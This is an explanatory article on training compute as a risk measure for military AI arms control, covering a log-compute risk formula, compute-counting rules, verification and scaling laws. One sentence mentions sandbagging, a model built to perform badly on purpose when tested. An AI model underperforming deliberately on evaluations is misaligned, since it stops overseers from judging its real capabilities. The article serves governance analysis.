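# Training Compute as a Risk Indicator for Military AI, and Why Risk Formulas Take Its Logarithm

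## The risk formula and its parts

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can usually do more damage, so governments and researchers use training compute as a rough indicator of risk. Most of this work concerns general-purpose models, such as large language models. A smaller group of proposals would apply the measure to military AI to help decide which systems an arms control agreement should restrict.

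The clearest of these proposals dates from 2026. Li, Zhu and Lyu, in *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, give an AI system a risk score by adding up three ingredients:

R = α·log10(C) + β·D_sens + γ·A_ind

R is the score. C stands for "computational scale", which in this literature usually means training compute. The base-10 logarithm, log10, turns a very large count into a small number. D_sens is the sensitivity of the data, and A_ind is an index of the system's autonomy. The Greek letters are weights, fixed numbers that set how much each term counts towards the score.

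### What the formula fixes and what it leaves open

Li and colleagues argue that treaties for physical weapons, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, cannot work on software. They would have regulators examine the trained model and the record of how its developers made it. High-risk systems would be sorted by their score R into legal tiers, which set the legal threshold for an "algorithmic weapon". International monitors would then check compliance using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

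The abstract that presents the equation gives its form but not the details needed to score a real system. It assigns no values to α, β or γ. It sets no scale for data sensitivity or autonomy, so a D_sens of 1 could be at the top of the range or near the bottom. It also omits the number of legal tiers, the scores that separate them, and the unit of C. For a model with a C of 10^24 operations, whose logarithm is 24, compute adds 24 points to the score if α is 1 and 2.4 if α is 0.1. Whether either figure is large depends on the other two terms and on the cut-offs between tiers.

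The venue may partly explain the brevity. ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, lists the paper without naming a workshop, but it was probably part of AI for Peace, a workshop at the conference in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026. The workshop's call for papers listed AI disarmament among its topics and asked for papers of up to four pages, including work in progress. A formula in such a paper is best read as a sketch of how a treaty body might score systems, rather than a tested instrument. It is still worth examining because it implies that, other things equal, more training compute means more military risk, and each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of risk.

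### Training, operations and logarithms

A modern AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a plan, called the architecture, for combining them with the user's input. Before training, the parameters are more or less random and the output is useless. During training, the computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is whatever comes next in it. Researchers call the measured error the "loss", and a training run repeats this correction an enormous number of times to reduce it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that the amount of arithmetic depends on such things as the architecture,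 the number of parameters, the volume of data and how many times the developer reuses it.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) performed during training. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. For example, calculating 3.2 × 1.5 takes one FLOP.

The count is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures speed in operations per second, as kilometres per hour measures speed and kilometres measure distance. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give an example with the A100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Its rated speed for one common number format is 312 trillion FLOP/s, so one A100 running at that speed for a week (604,800 seconds) performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOPs. Chips with different speeds can reach the same count. According to the notes to a draft treaty,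 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sixteen H100 chips, the A100's successor, would take about a week to complete a training run of 10^22 FLOPs. Sixteen A100s at their rated speed would need a little over three weeks. C would be the same in both cases because the formula doesn't include how long the training took.

The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which ten must be raised to produce it. The logarithm of 10^18 is 18, and that of 10^26 is 26, so a difference of 8 represents a factor of one hundred million. Numbers between whole powers of ten have fractional logarithms, and the A100's week of work comes out at 20.3. The simplest reason for taking the logarithm is that training runs differ so widely in size that raw counts would make anything added to them negligible. One unit on this scale is an order of magnitude,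 or a factor of ten. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26. Under the formula, the second model scores exactly α more than the first.

### What "risk" can mean here

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. This definition separates several things that everyday talk about "risky AI" confuses. A model's capability is what it can do. Whether someone will use it to hurt people depends on motive and opportunity, and how much harm follows depends on the target, the defences and the people who might intervene. A program that identifies vehicles in drone footage has the same capability on a border patrol as in an artillery unit, but the risk is very different.

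Industries with long safety records state risk in units that people can check. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it exceeds one in ten thousand per year of plant operation. R has no such unit, so no one could check a score of 30 against accident records. At most, R can rank systems from less to more worrying.

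The order also rests on an incomplete view of risk. Compute affects what a model can do, and data sensitivity plausibly does too, since a model trained on classified sensor data may be able to do things that others cannot. Autonomy has more effect on how far an error or an attack goes before a person can stop it, and history offers some support for counting it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an incident in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, declared a false alarm instead of reporting an attack to his leaders. With a more obedient officer on duty, the danger would have been far greater, even though the system's capability would have been the same.

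None of the three terms plainly covers intent. Heim and Koessler list several influences on risk outside the model itself: how many malicious actors there are and how able and willing they are to use AI, whether the technology helps attackers more than defenders, and how well a society can absorb an attack or a failure. If a neutral state and a state preparing an invasion each hold a copy of the same model, both copies get the same compute term. That term could reasonably indicate something narrower than risk, which may be called weaponisation potential: how far a model could be used, as it is or with slight changes, to cause harm or gain an advantage in conflict.

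### The chain from compute to harm

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. Regulators often use proxies. For example, the European Union's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, because counting users is simpler than measuring a platform's effect on society. Training compute is an indirect proxy for harm. More compute leads to more harm only if it lowers training error, the lower error improves general capability, that capability is useful in war, and its use causes harm.

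For civilian models, Heim and Koessler describe a shorter version, in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", although they defend its use. Compute and loss are the most closely correlated, and researchers have described their relationship with scaling laws, fitted equations that relate a model's error to its size, data or training compute. Capabilities improve less smoothly as loss falls. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least for a while, and on others scores have jumped after a long stretch of little progress. Capabilities correlate even less closely with risk, which also depends on intent and circumstance, as already explained.

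Military use adds a link, from general capability to usefulness in war, and specialists disagree about it. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that compute thresholds "falsely correlate compute quantities to the capabilities of AI models". They attribute the military value of a commercial model largely to the military data that armed forces and AI companies use to adapt it, and to the personal information it already contains, which can help with surveillance and targeting. If they are right, the data term in the formula deserves more attention than the compute term. Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, instead hypothesise that compute tracks specific risks more closely in military applications than in AI generally. They propose experiments on autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning to test this.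 They report no results, so the hypothesis remains a conjecture, though it would support the formula if confirmed.

Correlations multiply along a chain in which each quantity depends only on the one before it plus independent noise, so a chain of decent links can weaken quickly. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two quantities move together in perfect proportion and 0 means that a straight-line relationship gives no help in guessing one from the other. Take three quantities X, Y and Z, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that Y equals a times X plus noise, and Z equals b times Y plus noise, where the noise at each step is independent of everything earlier. The correlation between X and Y is then a, and the correlation between Y and Z is b. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z as ab times X plus noise, so the correlation between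 X and Z is a × b.

In an example with invented numbers, compute correlates with the fall in training error at 0.95, that fall correlates with general capability at 0.8, and capability correlates with harm at 0.5. If each step is the only path to the next, compute correlates with harm at 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.38. Squaring this shows that compute would account for about 14% of the variation in harm, with other factors accounting for the rest. The last step could be split in two to include usefulness in war. If the two new links were 0.7 each, they would multiply to 0.49, and the correlation between compute and harm would barely change. If they were 0.5 each, it would fall to 0.19.

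The real figure could be higher or lower, since the condition about a single path surely fails. Only a rich company or a state can pay for 10^26 operations, and a rich state also has the missiles, aircraft and sensors to connect a model to. Compute is therefore also linked to harm through wealth, which would raise the correlation. But more capable models can also be more accurate and harder to trick, which would lower the correlation by making some failures rarer, even as misuse becomes more dangerous. Heim and Koessler say that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. Even the sign of the last link is therefore an assumption, though a reasonable one where the concern is deliberate attack.

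### Why count operations anyway

The main argument for using compute as a risk indicator is that it can be measured. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits the number of operations because that number is relatively easy to define and measure, though it states that limits on what the trained system can do would have been preferable.

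A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, from the planned architecture and the amount of data, and has a strong reason to do so carefully because a large run costs millions of dollars. Capability tests cannot begin until there is a model to test. With a compute estimate, an arms control inspector can object to a system before it exists.

Training compute is also hard to manipulate downwards. With a given method, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model, and so loses some of the capability the measure is meant to detect. Test scores are easier to manipulate, because a developer can choose favorable tests or build a model that deliberately performs badly when tested, which is called sandbagging. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress in the field rather than evasion.

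The same authors made a first-pass comparison of possible measures for regulating general-purpose models. The selected ratings below are their judgements, not experimental results.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before training | Outsiders can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
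| Training data, by volume and quality | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high |
| Tests of model capability | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Compute scores highest on every criterion except how closely it is tied to harm, which is what a risk formula is meant to capture. Estimates of risk have the closest tie to harm but score lowest on ease of measurement.

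Outside verification matters most in a treaty between rivals. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, as Fujimoto and Benz recount, inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off. No instrument can similarly detect an AI model's harmful behaviour before it happens. But compute leaves physical traces. Large training runs often need thousands of specialised chips in one place and a lot of electricity, as Sastry and colleagues point out, and the data centre's owner can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design.

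That last advantage is smaller in the military case. A defence ministry that trains models in its own data centre has no outside supplier to ask, which is presumably why Li and colleagues turn to zero-knowledge proofs. Small systems also leave smaller physical traces. Sastry and colleagues, who make the general case for governing AI through compute, cite specialised military AI as a small-scale use that probably needs a different approach.

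How far regulators should rely on a crude measure depends on what they use it to decide. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that most of them set a compute threshold, a fixed amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Such a threshold can serve as an "initial filter" that picks out models for a closer look. The review also reports a worry among some researchers that scaling laws are patterns in past data rather than laws of nature, and that regulators should therefore combine several measures. Heim and Koessler advise pairing crude proxies with light, provisional requirements, such as notifying a regulator, and basing the final decision on safeguards on closer study of the model. The disarmament formula of Li and colleagues combines several measures, but its score is used for more than filtering. The score assigns the legal tier,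 which determines whether a piece of software counts as a weapon.

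## How training compute is counted

If a score decides whether software counts as a weapon, two inspectors need to get the same value of C. Li and colleagues don't explain how to calculate it, but civilian regulators have had to work it out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines both at greater length. The EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems, so a treaty body would have to adopt these rules separately.

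### Counting from the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer of the model and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so a model with P parameters needs about 2P operations per token. This computation is called the forward pass. Using a finished model requires only forward passes.

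Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works from the error back through the layers. At each layer it calculates how the error would change if the parameters changed, which shows how to correct them. It also calculates how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, and hands that result to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass costs 4P and the whole cycle costs 6P. Over D tokens, this gives:

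C ≈ 6 × P × D

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the training compute C is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Its base-10 logarithm is 24.8.

D counts a token each time the model trains on it. One model in the Commission's worked examples trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. The examples also show that a smaller model can have a larger C. A model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens has a C of 1.3 × 10^23, while one with more than six times as many parameters but only 3.3 trillion tokens has a C of 7.5 × 10^22.

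The formula leaves out the arithmetic for comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. The omission rarely matters much. For Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the simple formula, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 they get from a detailed calculation.

### Counting from the chips

The other method needs no knowledge of the model's design. It multiplies the number of chips (N) by the length of the run in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip (H) and the share of that peak the chips achieved (U):

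C = N × L × H × U

For example, a training run might use 10,000 chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, close to that of Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, the training compute C is 10^4 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Its base-10 logarithm is about 25.5.

Utilisation is usually the least certain of these numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%, so the same 10,000 chips would perform between 1.6 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 operations.

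The two methods generally agree well. For 23 models that had both kinds of estimate, Erben and colleagues found that the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and that regulators take the geometric mean, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. (In their annex they name the harmonic mean instead, but for two figures that differ by a factor of 1.4, the choice changes the result by about 1%.) The Commission asks for less. A developer may use any method that it believes to be accurate within 30%, and must document its assumptions.

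Hardware records don't fit the counting rules well because they cover all the work the chips did, including failed runs and unrelated jobs, and can't be used to separate two programs that shared a chip. An analyst can use the parameter method to assign each operation to a stage of training, but only if they know the architecture and the amount of data.

### A small image detector

A detector is a model that finds objects in an image and marks where they are. Many small detectors apply the same parameters repeatedly across the image, so the number of operations per pass depends on the image's size as well as the number of parameters. This makes the 6PD formula unsuitable for them, but they can use a more general formula from the Commission, which multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in one full pass, forward and backward.

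YOLOv5s, an open detector from the company Ultralytics, has about 7.2 million parameters and can run on the kind of small computer that a drone carries. According to its published specifications, it needs about 16.5 billion operations to process one image of 640 by 640 pixels. Ultralytics trained it with 300 passes over COCO, a public collection with about 118,000 training images. The backward pass costs about twice the forward pass, so each image costs three times 16.5 billion operations:

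C ≈ (16.5 × 10^9) × 3 × 118,000 × 300 ≈ 1.8 × 10^18

For YOLOv5s, the logarithm of training compute C is 18.2. YOLOv5x, the largest standard model in the same family, needs about 206 billion operations per image, which raises C to 2.2 × 10^19 and the logarithm to 19.3. Applying the formula 6PD to YOLOv5s, with each image counted as one token, would give a C of 1.5 × 10^15, which is more than a thousand times too low.

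Training the language model with 70 billion parameters took about 3.6 million times as much compute as training YOLOv5s. A detector for military vehicles would need different images, but a ministry that trained YOLOv5s on ten times as many images, with the same number of passes, would still use fewer than 2 × 10^19 operations.

### Which operations belong to the model

Neither method specifies which operations to include. To determine whether a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, the Commission says developers should count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. They can leave out safety tests and experiments that only added to the staff's knowledge. For other models, developers should count only the compute that directly contributed to changing the parameters.

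Erben and colleagues prefer a narrower test than the Commission's rule. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

Their test matters most for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The attempts can take far more computation than the updates to the model. AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to make each practice move and only 10^11 to learn from it. Erben and colleagues count both, because the practice games depended on what the program had learned so far. Leaving out the games would make C more than 500 times smaller.

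For language models, the gap has been much narrower. Developers usually begin with pre-training, a long training run on broad data, and then refine the model. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting pre-training alone, since refinement usually added about 1% and at most about 14%. Their exception was Swift, a small model for racing drones, which is closer to a weapon's control software than a chatbot is. The 1% figure is also out of date. Erben and colleagues report that about 20% of the compute for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, went to training after pre-training. Refinement may also have a large effect even when it uses little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

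The two European documents differ on synthetic data, which is training data that another model produced. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute for generation when the data could be reused to train other models. Otherwise, they argue, a company that makes its own data would get a higher count than one that buys the same data. They acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the things to count.

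The disagreement can change C substantially. Suppose a model is trained entirely on text generated by another model of the same size, and the developer keeps one token in ten. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or 2P operations, so each token kept takes 20P operations to produce and another 6P to train on. Under the Commission's rule, which counts both, C is 26/6, or about 4.3, times what it would be under the narrower rule.

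Computers can store a number in 32 bits, 16 bits or fewer, and halving the bits typically doubles a chip's speed. Both documents count every operation equally, whatever the format, because models trained with equal numbers of operations perform almost equally well. The hardware method still requires the chip's peak speed for the format used in training, and using the speed for another format could put the result off by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues make an exception for models that store parameters in about one bit. They suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16, but they derive that figure from energy use, not from a count of operations.

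Sparse models activate only some of their parameters for each token. Erben and colleagues count only the active ones, which follows from counting the arithmetic the computer performs. A model with 600 billion parameters that used 40 billion per token would have a C of 3.6 × 10^24 after 15 trillion tokens. Counting every parameter would make C 15 times larger.

### A military system built on a commercial model

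A defence ministry that wants a language model for planning or intelligence work can fine-tune a commercial one, that is, continue its training on specialised data. Suppose it trains the model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens of military reports. This adds 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9, or 4.2 × 10^20 operations, which is 1/15,000 of the compute used in the original run. The logarithm of the compute is 20.6 for the fine-tuning alone and 24.8 with the original run included. The formula of Li and colleagues does not specify which to use, and the choice changes the score by 4.2α.

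When a developer starts from existing parameters, the European Commission counts the compute that produced them towards the new model's total. A separate rule decides who is legally responsible. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. The ministry in the example would need about 5 trillion more tokens to reach that level. If a treaty used the one-third rule to decide which systems to score, it would miss almost every military adaptation.

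Inheriting the base model's compute is the more sensible choice for a risk score, since the ministry receives the base model's abilities along with its parameters. But the compute term then barely changes with what the ministry did. Fine-tuning raises the logarithm by about 0.00003, so a translation aid and a targeting aid built on the same base would get almost the same compute term. Only the data and autonomy terms could reflect the military adaptation that Khlaaf and colleagues stress.

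Inheritance also doesn't cover distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" without copying its parameters. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher. If a student with 3 billion parameters learns from a trillion tokens written by the 70-billion-parameter model, training the student takes 1.8 × 10^22 operations and writing the tokens takes 1.4 × 10^23. Even if both are counted, the total is about 1.6 × 10^23, or 23.2 on the logarithmic scale. The ministry's score would have been at least 1.6α higher if it had copied the parameters. The student would probably be weaker than its teacher, so some reduction is fair, but the reduction need not match the loss of ability.

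If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, Erben and colleagues would by default count the combined model's training compute as 10^25 operations rather than 10^26, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way.

### Errors on the logarithmic scale

If the true value of C is k times the estimate, the logarithm is off by log10(k) and the score by α times that amount, regardless of the model's size. A threefold error changes log10(C) by 0.48 for both the small detector and the largest language model.

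The table puts measurement errors and disputes over counting rules on the same scale. The last four rows come from the examples above.

| Source of the difference | Factor in C | Change in log10(C) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate 30% too high | 1.3 | 0.11 |
| Average gap between the two methods | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| Threefold error | 3 | 0.48 |
| Thirtyfold error | 30 | 1.48 |
| Counting generation of synthetic data, one token in ten kept | 4.3 | 0.64 |
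| Counting all parameters of a sparse model | 15 | 1.18 |
| Counting AlphaGo Zero's practice games | 540 | 2.73 |
| Counting the base model of a fine-tuned system | 15,000 | 4.18 |

A developer with full records can measure C closely enough for most purposes. Its choice of counting rules can affect the result far more than measurement error does, so a treaty that used the formula would need to specify those rules. Measurement error still matters near a boundary between legal tiers. If an outside estimate of 6.3 × 10^24 might be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the logarithm lies between 24.3 and 25.3. That range would leave the model's tier undecided if the boundary were at 25, though no plausible measurement error would bring the estimate down to the level of YOLOv5s.

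### What developers disclose

Outsiders often have to make such estimates because companies publish less than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual assessment of AI developers, found that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects they were least open about. Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 for outsiders to check its training compute in detail, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for the model's successor, Llama 4.

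Epoch AI, a research organisation with a public database of AI models, takes compute figures from publications where it can. Otherwise it estimates them from the architecture and data, or from the hardware and the length of the training run. It labels its estimates "Confident" if they should be accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" within 10 and "Speculative" within 30. Epoch AI's *Changelog* defines confidence using 90% intervals, so the true value should fall outside the stated range about one time in ten. A "Speculative" figure could be 30 times too high or too low, a span of almost three units on the logarithmic scale.

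This uncertainty affects how many models a rule would cover. The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, reported in 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might be. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in its data to exceed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI counts only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate, so its data would not include a secret military model.

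Regulators can learn more than the public. According to the European Commission, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computing resources they used and give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. An arms control body would need a similar power over defence ministries, which are much less likely to grant it.

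### What outsiders could learn about a classified run

Without cooperation, outsiders would have to rely on the hardware method. Suppose intelligence analysts conclude that a military data centre holds between 5,000 and 20,000 chips of about 10^15 FLOP/s and that a training run lasted between 30 and 180 days. With utilisation between 20% and 60%, C could be anywhere from 2.6 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^26, and its logarithm from 24.4 to 26.3. This range assumes that the chips were used for a single model the whole time. If they weren't, the upper figure is only a maximum.

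Erben and colleagues distinguish between checking a training run that a developer has declared and finding an undeclared one. For declared runs, inspectors could check whether the hardware estimate matches the parameter estimate. The zero-knowledge proofs that Li and colleagues propose could also help verify declared runs, but a proof about one run can't show that there were no others.

To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest identifying cloud companies' customers, keeping a register of large computing clusters, inferring compute from a model's test performance and protecting whistleblowers. Most of these work poorly against a state with its own data centres, and outsiders can't test a model without access to it. Whistleblower protection would require a government to shield people who reveal its military secrets. That leaves the register, which could at least show which states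 can carry out a very large run.

The register would not help inspectors detect the training of small models. At 40% utilisation, one chip rated at 10^15 FLOP/s could perform the 1.8 × 10^18 operations needed to train YOLOv5s in about 75 minutes. At a tenth of that utilisation, it would take about half a day. An inspector would have to see that particular chip's logs to know the run had taken place.

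## How well compute predicts general capability

An accurate value of C is useful only if it indicates what the trained model can do. Researchers have studied this relationship most closely in language models, where they can compare hundreds of models of different sizes. Compute predicts training error very well, test scores less well, and which of two similar models is more capable poorly. The relationship also changes over time as developers learn to train more capable models with the same number of operations.

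### Training error and the power law

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. The loss on a single token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

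When compute was the limiting factor and went to the best mix of model size and training, the loss L followed a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how it is split into tokens. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, because it multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A loss of 3 would fall to 2.67, and the typical probability would rise from 5% to 7%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

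The size of the cut does not depend on the starting point, because C cancels out:

L(10C) / L(C) = 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89

Going from 10^18 to 10^19 operations lowers the loss by the same percentage as going from 10^23 to 10^24, although the second step adds 100,000 times as many operations. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the power law gives a straight line:

log10(L) = constant − 0.05 × log10(C)

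This power law is the technical basis for putting log10(C) into a risk formula. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the training loss by the same percentage, and the logarithm turns equal ratios of compute into equal steps. The absolute cuts get smaller, however. Starting from a loss of 3, three successive tenfold increases remove 0.33, 0.29 and 0.26. A score that adds α for every order of magnitude assumes that each cut adds the same amount of ability, which the power law doesn't establish.

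### Balancing parameters and data

Kaplan and colleagues expected their curve to flatten eventually, since no model can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor into the equation. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the loss to the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D:

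L = E + A / P^x + B / D^y

E is the lowest possible loss, set by the unpredictability of the text itself. The next term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited training. A, B, x and y are constants fitted to the data. Because C is about 6PD, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can use more parameters only by training on fewer tokens. The best choice minimizes the sum of the two added losses.

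Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 3.2 times larger and train it on about 3.2 times as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Several companies had followed that advice in building very large models, including Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks, even though the two models would have had the same compute term in a risk formula.

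The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the paper and fitted the equation again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, and rounding had made the printed constants worse. The margins of error were also far too narrow. By the estimate of Besiroglu and colleagues, margins that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their corrected equation is:

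L = 1.82 + 482 / P^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

The correction supported the practical advice. The new constants imply a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, while the old ones implied about 70.

If a developer keeps P and D in balance, both penalties shrink in proportion to C^(−xy/(x+y)), or about C^−0.18 with the corrected constants. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 34% of the reducible loss, the part above the floor. This is a much larger percentage than Kaplan and colleagues' 11%, but of a much smaller quantity. For Chinchilla, the equation gives a total loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible, so removing 34% of that part lowers the total by less than 3%.

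Many developers now depart from the balance on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising the loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may train a small model for much longer, because a small model is cheaper to run. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has a C of 7.2 × 10^23, but the corrected equation predicts the same loss for a balanced model with a C of about 1.3 × 10^23. The compute term would overstate the small model's ability by about 0.7α, though this estimate applies the equation to far more data than was used to fit it.

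Such extrapolation is risky in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, since the slope can differ from one range or type of training to another. Fitting the law also involves some guesswork. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the standard procedure starts from a grid of initial values whose limits and spacing are "entirely heuristic".

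### From training error to test scores

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but an arms inspector is more interested in what the model can do, and test scores are closer to that. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After adjusting for the developer and the release period, it found that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of the score, ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the share of correct answers.

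This relationship is an S-shaped curve when plotted against log10(C). Ten times the compute, which is one step on the logarithmic scale, would raise a score of 10% by about 10 points, a score of 50% by about 19 points, and a score of 90% by about 5 points. The curve flattens at the top partly because no model can score above 100% on the test, however capable it becomes.

Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among models from ten major developers. Much of the rest came from lasting differences between companies and unexplained differences between individual models. Even within the same company, after adjusting for release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. With equal compute, the less efficient model could score 50% and the more efficient one 78%.

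For the highest-scoring model in each period, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of performance to compute in the earliest period and 88% in the latest. The top models' compute grew almost 5,000-fold in that time, which outweighed the other influences. Compute is therefore a better guide to how far the leading models have advanced than to how any particular model compares with its peers. An arms control body would need to judge both.

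### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers call an ability "emergent" if it seems to appear suddenly once models pass a certain scale. If such jumps are common, a compute term that rises smoothly will give no warning of when a model becomes dangerous. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that researchers have demonstrated scaling laws only for loss, and that these laws have a poor record of predicting specific abilities.

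Heim and Koessler suggest that some of the jumps come from how people score tests. A mathematics test may hide steady progress by giving credit only for exactly right answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes the task about 0.1% of the time. At 70% per step, it succeeds about 3% of the time, and at 90%, about 35%. Accuracy per step rises by 20 points each time, but a tester who records only completed tasks would see little improvement at first and then a large jump.

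This explanation makes the jumps easier to understand, but they can still cause harm. A ten-step attack does damage only if it works, so a jump in completed tasks has real consequences for victims. A forecaster could anticipate the jump by tracking accuracy per step, but would have to know in advance which underlying measure to track, which Heim and Koessler call a complex problem in itself.

Compute predicts some abilities better than others. Hooker reports that code generation has followed a fairly predictable power law over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved much more erratically. A single compute term cannot reflect these differences, since it rises at the same rate whatever the ability. Many published scaling laws are also based on fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires training another model.

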